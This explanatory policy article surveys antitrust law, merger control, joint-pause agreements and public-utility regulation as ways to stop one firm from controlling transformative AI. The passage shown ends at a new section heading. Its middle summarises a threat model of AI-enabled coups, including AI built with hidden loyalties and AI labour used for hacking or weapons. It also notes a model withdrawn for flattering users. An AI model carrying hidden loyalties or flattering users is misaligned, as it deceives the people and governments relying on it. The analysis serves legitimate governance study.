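# Legal instruments for preventing a single firm from controlling transformative AI

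## What control of transformative AI by one firm would mean

A small number of private companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the law mostly treats them like any other company. Since the 2010s, researchers and officials have debated whether existing law would be enough if one company controlled AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power. They have discussed six kinds of instrument: antitrust law, regulation as a public utility, private commitments to share profits, government shareholdings, nationalization and an international joint venture. Some of these are more than a century old, while others exist only as proposals. Most of the relevant law is American because most of the leading developers are American companies.

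### Transformative AI and a decisive lead

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the original definition, which compared AI to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The post also gave a more detailed test. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would probably also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI-centered technology would probably qualify too if they drove the transition directly.

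The definition depends on effects, so a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. It need not be an artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) or a superintelligence (one far beyond people in virtually every field). Economists now use the term too, and *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* makes the same comparison with the industrial revolution. The definition is hard to use in law because effects on that scale become clear only afterwards. A statute would need to use some earlier, measurable sign in their place.

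A decisive capability lead is a lead in AI so large that rivals and governments could not catch up with the leader or effectively resist it. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes as defining it as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The bar here is somewhat lower, since a firm could be impossible to catch and beyond the reach of the law without being able to rule the world. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes the limiting case, in which one nation, organization or individual owns and controls everything. The paper claims that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to superintelligent AI than in ordinary times, but does not claim that the limiting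 case is likely.

The argument that a small lead could become decisive depends on AI progress accelerating. Suppose two firms follow the same path and one is six months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI systems take over more of the research and the doubling time falls to three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that when growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even when all firms follow the same path. Researchers disagree about whether AI progress will behave like this and for how long. Even if it does, courts could still be well able to enforce the law against a firm with a fourfold lead on some measure of capability.

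### The leading developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Which of them ranks first depends on the evaluation. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. On Arena, a website where users choose between anonymous answers, three Gemini 4 models held the top three places in the week of November 16 to 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology outlet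 IT之家.

On the public evidence, none of the three holds a decisive capability lead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, judged in June that all three had been within a few months of one another. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, expects OpenAI to fall behind because Anthropic's stock market listing gave it a source of capital that OpenAI lacks. The November rankings do not yet support this forecast.

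Public rankings cover only released models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company might use its own AI to speed up its research, almost entirely through better software, and go through an "intelligence explosion" (AI building better AI in a rapid loop) with no warning signs visible from outside. A government that relied on public rankings could be late to learn of a decisive lead.

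### Market share, setting terms and power that rivals the state's

People who worry about one firm controlling AI may have quite different situations in mind, and the choice of legal instrument depends a good deal on which one they mean.

The mildest form of control is a large market share. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found the market for general-purpose AI highly concentrated, because a state-of-the-art model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and because early success tends to reinforce itself. Anthropic, for example, receives 55% of what businesses spend on calling language models from their own software, according to a figure that Pejic takes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The figure misses much of Google's business, because Google bundles its models with its office and cloud products, and it excludes consumers, among whom ChatGPT still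 dominates. A 55% share gives Anthropic rather little control over its customers as long as they can leave, and Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable.

A firm can set terms for everyone else when others need something that only it has. Anthropic came near this position in 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that Anthropic gave privileged access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defenses. Although its reasons were respectable, a private company decided who could protect themselves first, and this power did not depend on its market share. A later version of the post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it needs an American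 company's permission to defend its digital infrastructure.

Control of transformative AI could also give a firm power that rivals the state's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse spreads power through a society. AI that could replace those people would remove this check. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, and could direct more labor toward weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. A few executives with exclusive access to that workforce might use it to design weapons, break into a military's automated systems, or build hidden loyalties into the AI they sell to the government. The estimate depends on the large assumption that AI systems will come to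 use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, and all the scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when the paper came out in April 2025. Forethought considers the danger serious even with several companies leading AI development, and much greater with one.

### Fear of the company and fear of the government

People who most fear private control tend to stress that nobody elected those in charge. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay "in the hands of oligarchs". *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also uneasy about private companies building AI. He would prefer some form of joint governance to control by the government alone.

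Others think government control could be worse than control by one firm. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, and that the current demands are another example. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) favors limited public stakes but warns that a government that is at once a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority may treat it leniently, and that a government with power over the models may use them for surveillance or ideological control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a joint project between companies and a US-led group of allied governments, but acknowledges that it would concentrate power further,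 from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one.

Fears of corporate and government control of AI have more in common than the polemics suggest. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and advises governments not to centralize AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. On that view, the danger is anyone, public or private, having sole command of the best systems. A legal instrument that transfers those systems from a company to a president would therefore solve perhaps half of the problem.

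### What law can reach in a company

Law can act on four things about an AI company: its profits, outsiders' access to its models, its decisions and its assets. A tax or a binding promise can redirect profits. Access covers who may use the models, at what price, and whether customers get the same version that the company keeps for itself. Decisions are made through shareholder votes and the board. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest choices. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its most important assets are the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model), the compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run it) and the staff.

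A firm can have one kind of control without the others. A company could give away most of its profits and still decide alone who uses its best model. It could also sell access to everyone on equal terms while its founder kept all the voting rights. The assets are also hard to control, since anyone with enough compute can run a copy of the weights, and courts do not order engineers to keep working for an employer they want to leave.

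The six families of instrument reach different parts of this list:

- Antitrust law works mainly on assets and access, because a court can order a firm to sell a business or to deal with its rivals.
- Public-utility regulation works on access, by fixing whom the firm must serve and on what terms, and on profits through the price.
- Private commitments work mostly on profits, as with a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away a set share of any extremely large future profits.
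- Government stakes reach profits through ordinary shares, and decisions through a golden share, which lets its holder veto named company decisions whatever its economic stake.
- Nationalization, the transfer of a firm's ownership or effective control to the state, reaches the assets and, through them, most of the rest.
- An international joint venture would put the most important assets under a body that several governments run together.

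### How law binds a company

The most general instrument is a statute, a law that a legislature passes and that binds everyone it describes. Many statutes give powers to a regulator, an agency that can order a particular company to, for instance, open its records or lower a price. The company can usually challenge the order in court. A judge can also issue an injunction, which is a command to do something or stop doing it. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with mounting fines and sometimes with jail for the people responsible. If the government and a company settle a lawsuit, the judge can approve the terms as a consent decree and enforce them in the same way.

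Other legal instruments are based on agreement or ownership. A contract generally binds only its parties, who can agree to change it, and the usual remedy for a breach is money. Shares give their holders votes, dividends or vetoes, as set out in company law and the company's charter. A government can seize the property itself, but the US Constitution requires just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. A treaty binds the states that join it, and generally applies to a company only once each government has put the terms into domestic law.

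Legal instruments work only if the state can enforce them, for example by freezing a bank account or sending marshals to a data center. This makes the difference between market share and state-like power important in practice. A company with 55% of a market is no harder to sue than one with 5%, but a company whose systems run the banks and guard the army's networks might be.

### Before a lead and after it

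The instruments also differ in timing. Before any firm has a decisive lead, legislators and companies can put in place license conditions, golden shares, and windfall clauses, which companies sign while enormous profits are still hypothetical. Other instruments, such as a suit to break up a monopolist or the seizure of a company, normally respond to power that already exists.

One reason to act early, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that most parties would benefit from agreeing to an insurance-like scheme to share the gains from superintelligent AI while nobody knows who will build it. Once the winner is known, it has little reason to sign. They also expect events to move much faster than governments can negotiate and ratify a treaty. But early rules rest on forecasts, so they may burden firms that never become dominant or rely on a measure of capability that soon becomes obsolete.

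Five questions help in judging any of these instruments:

1. What sets it off? Some tools apply from the day they become law. Others wait for a trigger, an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that brings a legal power or duty into force, and somebody must be able to observe it.
2. Who enforces it? The answer might be a regulator, a court, a shareholder, a foreign government or the company's own board, and they differ in independence and in technical skill.
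3. How long does it take, from the first sign of trouble to a change in what the company can do? Appeals count.
4. What does it reach: profits, access, decisions or assets?
5. What happens if the firm refuses? A company might pay the fine and carry on, move its weights abroad, or withdraw a service on which the government depends.

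## Antitrust law against a leading AI firm

Antitrust law already applies to AI companies, so enforcers can use it without a new statute. It forbids several ways to dominate an industry, such as buying up rivals or cutting them off from suppliers and customers. But a firm could gain a decisive capability lead just by developing much better AI than its rivals, which antitrust law does not forbid.

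### The case for acting before the market closes

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, competition law professors Stucke and Ezrachi use the history of the big technology companies to argue for early action. In many digital markets, a company with more users collects more data, which it uses to improve its product and attract still more users. A platform also becomes more useful as sellers and developers join. Past some point the market tips toward the leader, and rivals cannot restore competition through spending alone. Microsoft spent billions on its search engine Bing, but Google still dominated search in 2024. Many competition officials have admitted to Stucke and Ezrachi that their agencies missed or underrated these dynamics while Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were growing. Fines and slow lawsuits did not restore competition afterwards, and Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that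 keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

The same thing could happen at several points in the AI supply chain. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, three companies lead in cloud computing, and a handful of developers train the models that other businesses build into their products. Stucke and Ezrachi's benchmark for a competitive market has several rivals in each layer and no company in more than one layer. Google operates in every layer, designing chips, renting out computing, training Gemini and distributing it through its search engine and phones. A company in that position could put a rival developer at a disadvantage without having the better model. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favoring its own AI through lower prices, preferential access to compute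 or bundling.

A developer that is six months behind can keep competing only while it can buy chips, rent data centers and reach customers. Antitrust enforcers who protect that access make it less likely that a small lead becomes permanent. The Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute, two American research groups critical of concentrated corporate power, favor this kind of intervention. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) lists some of the bolder proposals. One is structural separation, a rule that forbids a company to own two linked lines of business. It would keep cloud providers from competing in AI models. Another proposal would stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

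This seems to be the best use of antitrust law against the danger of a single firm controlling AI, although the history behind it fits AI imperfectly. People can switch between ChatGPT and Claude fairly easily, and the cost of compute probably does more than network effects to keep newcomers out. The bolder proposals could also backfire. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on money and computing from much larger technology companies. A ban on such investments might leave the market to whichever company could fund itself, unless the same law also split Google's models from its cloud business.

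### What a monopolization claim requires

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolize a market. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a firm commits this offense if it has monopoly power in a relevant market and gained or kept that power willfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

Monopoly power means the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and courts usually infer it from a large market share. The market consists of the products that customers treat as substitutes. Economists test a proposed market by asking whether a single seller of everything in it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to another product, the economists add that product to the market and repeat the test.

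Antitrust law is awkward to apply to AI. Berin, Suzor and Cerione point out in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* that courts will have to decide whether models, chips and cloud services are separate markets or one. Many chatbots are also free, so the harm to customers may be worse quality, while the usual test is whether prices rise. No statute sets the market share that counts as a monopoly. In a much-cited 1945 opinion on the aluminum maker Alcoa, the court considered 90% enough, 60 to 64% doubtful and 33% too little. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models, which would probably fall short even if a court accepted that spending as a market.

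The second element requires conduct that shuts out rivals by some means other than a better offer. A company might make its suppliers promise not to serve competitors, or sell below cost until rivals leave and then raise its prices to recover the loss. A company that becomes a monopolist without such conduct has broken no law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court added that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices, reasoning that the prospect of such profits encourages companies to take risks and innovate. An AI developer that had spent tens of billions of dollars on research could cite this reasoning with some justification.

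Enforcers can sue before a monopoly is complete. A claim of attempted monopolization requires exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which covers somewhat more conduct than the Sherman Act. Both routes require wrongdoing by the company.

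### The leading model as an essential facility

Suppose a company does nothing more than refuse to let rivals use its best model. The usual argument for forcing it to share is the essential-facilities doctrine, which goes back to a 1912 case about railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis. Under the version that a federal appeals court set out in 1983, a plaintiff must show four things:

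- A monopolist controls the facility.
- Competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist has denied them its use.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

A transformative model might one day meet this test. In 2026 the claim would probably fail on the second condition, because the three leading developers keep duplicating one another's abilities within months.

The essential facilities doctrine has a shaky legal basis. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognized the doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it. Companies are generally free to choose their customers. The best-known exception comes from a 1985 case about ski passes in Aspen, in which a firm ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival and seemed willing to lose money to hurt it. Under that precedent, a developer that abruptly cut off a competitor after selling it access for years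 would run some legal risk, while one that had never sold access would run very little.

The Court also had practical reasons, since forced sharing can weaken the incentive to build the facility and requires judges to set prices and terms. For an AI model, a judge would have to decide how much computing power each rival could use, whether rivals get the version that the company's own staff use, and whether they may use its answers to train their own models. A standing regulator could make these decisions better than a court.

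### European law on dominant firms

European law gives enforcers broader powers than American law does. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50%, and abuse can include charging unfair prices, which American antitrust law does not prohibit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

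The European Commission can also act before it finishes an investigation. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business interface so that rival AI assistants could use it. According to Vaithyanathan, Meta had introduced fees that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. Brazil, Italy and Türkiye also issued orders against Meta's restrictions. These cases are good examples of the early action that Stucke and Ezrachi want, because they concern distribution in a market that has not yet settled.

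EU law is closer to American law on refusals to share. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about the home delivery of newspapers, the Court of Justice set a strict test. A dominant company must share an asset only if competitors cannot do without it, the refusal would eliminate competition from them, and the company has no objective justification. The Court relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Google's software for cars, but only for platforms that the owner had developed for other companies to use as well. The strict test would still apply to a model that a company keeps for itself.

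The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on companies it calls gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and offers a service listed in the Act, such as a search engine or an app store, that has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, rank its own products above those of competitors. Vaithyanathan notes that the Act does not cover the shareholdings and compute contracts through which one company comes to depend on another. Some proposals would extend the Act's approach to cloud providers and to the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

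### A lead won purely by research

Suppose Firm A, through its own research, trains a model far beyond anyone else's. It has bought no competitors and signed no exclusive contracts. It uses the model only inside the company, mostly to design the next one, and still sells an older model that has 30% of the market. A year later nobody can catch up, and a government lawyer wants to sue under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

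The lawyer would first have trouble defining the market, because nobody buys or sells the best model, so it has no price, customers or market share. In the market for models that are on sale, Firm A's 30% is below even the share that the court in *Alcoa* considered too small for a monopoly. The lawyer could propose a market for AI research itself, since American agencies have sometimes considered competition in research when reviewing mergers. Measuring Firm A's power in such a market would be hard, and judges would have no settled method for it.

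The conduct element fails more clearly. Firm A's lead comes from a superior product, which is lawful under *Grinnell*. Its refusal to sell the model to rivals does not end any earlier arrangement, because it has never sold the model to anyone. A charge of attempted monopolization also fails for lack of anticompetitive conduct, even if executives' emails show an intent to monopolize. The firm has made no acquisitions that merger law could cover, and it has no agreements with competitors. In Europe, it may not be dominant in any market, and even if it were, its refusal to share the model would be lawful under *Bronner*. The Digital Markets Act relies on user counts, and the model has no users outside the company.

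A leading AI firm would become vulnerable to antitrust claims once it used its lead to harm competition. Ordinary antitrust law would apply if it made data centers promise not to serve competitors, or if it bought its nearest rival. The firm could also face a claim if it used its model to enter a new industry, such as drug design, and sold below cost there until the existing companies left the market. But a lawsuit of normal length could be too slow to matter.

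Developers probably won't keep their best models entirely to themselves as long as they need revenue from those models to pay for the next ones. But Anthropic went part of the way by limiting Mythos to selected partners, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving its own successors might have good reason to go further.

### Partnerships that merger control misses

Merger review is well suited to early action because it can stop a deal before it does harm. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It applies even if the buyer does not gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated it by acquiring a 23% stake in General Motors. However, the American rules on notifying deals in advance leave gaps. A contract for computing normally does not count as an acquisition. A share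 in a partnership or limited liability company requires notification only if it gives the buyer a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the business closes.

In many other countries, authorities first ask whether the buyer has gained enough influence to count as control. By Vaithyanathan's count, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies since late 2023, and in nearly all cases decided that merger law did not apply.

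British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review a deal when one company acquires "material influence" over another's policy, or later moves from material influence to actual control. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, had informal access to OpenAI's governance, was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and had an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property. But this influence dated from 2019, so the CMA had to ask whether Microsoft had since gained control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not.

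The CMA gave particular weight to signs that OpenAI was becoming more independent. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and arranged a bank credit line. Microsoft had also exchanged its exclusive right to supply compute for a right of first refusal, which allowed OpenAI to build data centers with SoftBank and Oracle. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as well and disclosed a stake of about 27% in the restructured company.

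Vaithyanathan objects that OpenAI never became independent, because the relationship changed its legal form several times and stopped short of the threshold each time. Lawyers can plan around a threshold they know in advance, and advisory firms openly help clients do so. This is a fair criticism of the test, but the outcome was arguably not so bad. OpenAI became freer to buy compute elsewhere, and a stricter rule might have prevented an investment that gave Google a serious rival. Vaithyanathan accepts that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investments, and that regulators would need new kinds of evidence to distinguish the two.

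Authorities sometimes stretch the existing rules. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. The UK's CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it. Brazil ordered a review under a special power to examine deals below its revenue thresholds.

Private plaintiffs can also challenge a partnership as illegal conduct. Berin and colleagues report that ChatGPT users sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that its exclusive cloud deal had restricted OpenAI's supply of compute, raised subscription prices and lowered quality. Such a claim does not depend on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it comes after the contract has had its effect.

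### Inquiries under way in December 2026

The inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face may have the widest consequences. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. According to Bologa, the Justice Department is examining whether the deal could close off an important distribution channel or tie the site's users to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' hardware, and European regulators are examining the pledge. Ten civil society organizations have urged European authorities to open an investigation.

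The Commission may have trouble taking the case. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. In 2024 the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold, after Italy referred the deal to Brussels. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia argued in court that the review should not have taken place. The ruling is due on December 16, 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of important AI companies that have little revenue.

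Arm licenses processor designs to many other chipmakers and has begun to compete with some of them in data center chips. In the United States, the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control of the designs to gain an advantage. The European Commission also has an open case on whether Google's dominance lets it use publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI on terms that rivals cannot get.

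These inquiries could keep chips, data and distribution open to challengers. But none of them concerns how far ahead a developer's models are, so enforcers could succeed in all of them without affecting Firm A.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law also restricts what competitors may do together, which could block a joint slowdown by all the leading AI developers. If AI progress is accelerating, such a slowdown would make it less likely that a small lead becomes decisive, while a slowdown by only one company would mostly let another take the lead. In mid-2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

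*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) examines whether competing labs could legally pause AI development together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

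The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead works through a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. Felstead considers three versions:

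| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Weakness or strength as a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody can count on rivals to stop |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still cuts another's output | The auditor can trigger pauses across companies |
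| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation | Commitments and penalties make it more likely to hold |

The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

A safety defense might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead grants that judges might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits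 from state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal administration cannot restrain.

### The dispute over an exemption

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

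Officials criticized the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). In his view, regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate. The administration later dismissed the request, which Law360 describes as seeking a broad exemption, as "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

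Congress had been more open to an antitrust exemption, at least for a time. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defense bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). But Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal in public when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to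 a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably to prove an agreement. Publicly supporting a proposal does not commit a company to any particular action, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that plausibly suggest a real agreement. But even a weak case could discourage cooperation. This one was filed before the companies had adopted any formal pause, and it bears out Felstead's warning about class actions.

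Many critics of an antitrust exemption still want some safety cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, the counterproposal from the Open Markets side, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse but offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many would welcome guidance from the agencies, including business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it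 intends to challenge the company's plan.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or agreeing on how to report incidents. It would do less for a binding pause, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in late September did not need to address this problem. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which a company can adopt alone.

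An agreement to slow down could prevent one company from pulling away, but it could also protect its signatories from competition with newcomers and one another. Felstead therefore opposes a general antitrust exemption and considers a statute the cleanest solution, because if Congress ordered developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying the order would plainly not be a conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved toward this position, outlining legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. A statute would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, and the company with the largest lead would have the most reason to refuse.

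## Regulating the leading firm as a public utility

Public-utility regulation allows a market to have one very large supplier but controls how that supplier treats everyone else. American railroads, electricity networks and telephone companies have operated under rules about whom they must serve and what they may charge. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose applying these tools to AI. They want rules in place before harm occurs, because antitrust suits come afterwards, deal with one company at a time and leave technical decisions to judges with little expertise. They also expect that a richer AI industry would have more political power to block regulation later.

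Proponents of utility regulation reject the common objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate, because the concentrated supply chain behind the models has kept its basic structure even as the models constantly improve.

### When one supplier is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms producing Q1 and Q2 is:

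C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs one cent. A single firm that answers 200 billion queries spends $1 billion on training and $2 billion on answers, or 1.5 cents per query. If two firms split those queries equally, each has to train its own model, so together they spend $4 billion, or 2 cents per query. The single firm could charge 1.8 cents per query and make a profit, but the two rivals would lose money at that price. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argues that some machine-learning applications have costs like these.

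Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at roughly $1 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at roughly $5 billion, against more than $10 billion in revenue. In the example above, a second firm duplicates one training run, however many queries there are. This adds a third to the total cost at 200 billion queries but only about 1% at 10 trillion, so the formal condition for a natural monopoly still holds but matters little at the larger scale.

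However, Goldstein and Salib probably underestimate the fixed costs. A developer must also pay for research, failed experiments and engineers before it answers a single query. They write that frontier companies are putting all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. According to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went on serving customers, so not all of it is a fixed cost, but a newcomer would probably still need far more than $1 billion to reach the frontier.

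Goldstein and Salib make two better points. A firm that runs out of data center capacity cannot keep answering queries at one cent each, and a second supplier with its own chips may then be cheaper. Customers also want different things from their models. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, even if one firm could serve everybody at a lower cost.

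### Whether user data locks in a leader

Narechania and Sitaraman think a leading firm could also extend its lead through its customers. Their use of its products would generate data for improving them, which would attract more customers, and the same loop helped the big technology companies. Rivals would have less data to train on, and their data would be less relevant.

Goldstein and Salib argue that developers no longer improve their best models mainly by training on user data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematical question, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. Engineers supply the problems and virtual environments, so a developer with few customers can also use this method. More user data can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively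 flattering, partly through training on users' approval. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law journal article, also concludes that competition authorities have overstated the advantage that data gives large platforms.

This answer is good for mathematics and programming but weaker for work that a computer cannot easily check, such as negotiating a contract. For such work, customers' corrections may be the best training material. Goldstein and Salib allow for a similar possibility with a model that learns an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the techniques that can favor the first firm, because the feedback may come from users.

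Both arguments are about customers. A developer whose models help to build their successors could pull ahead without having any.

### Cheap followers and the leader's methods

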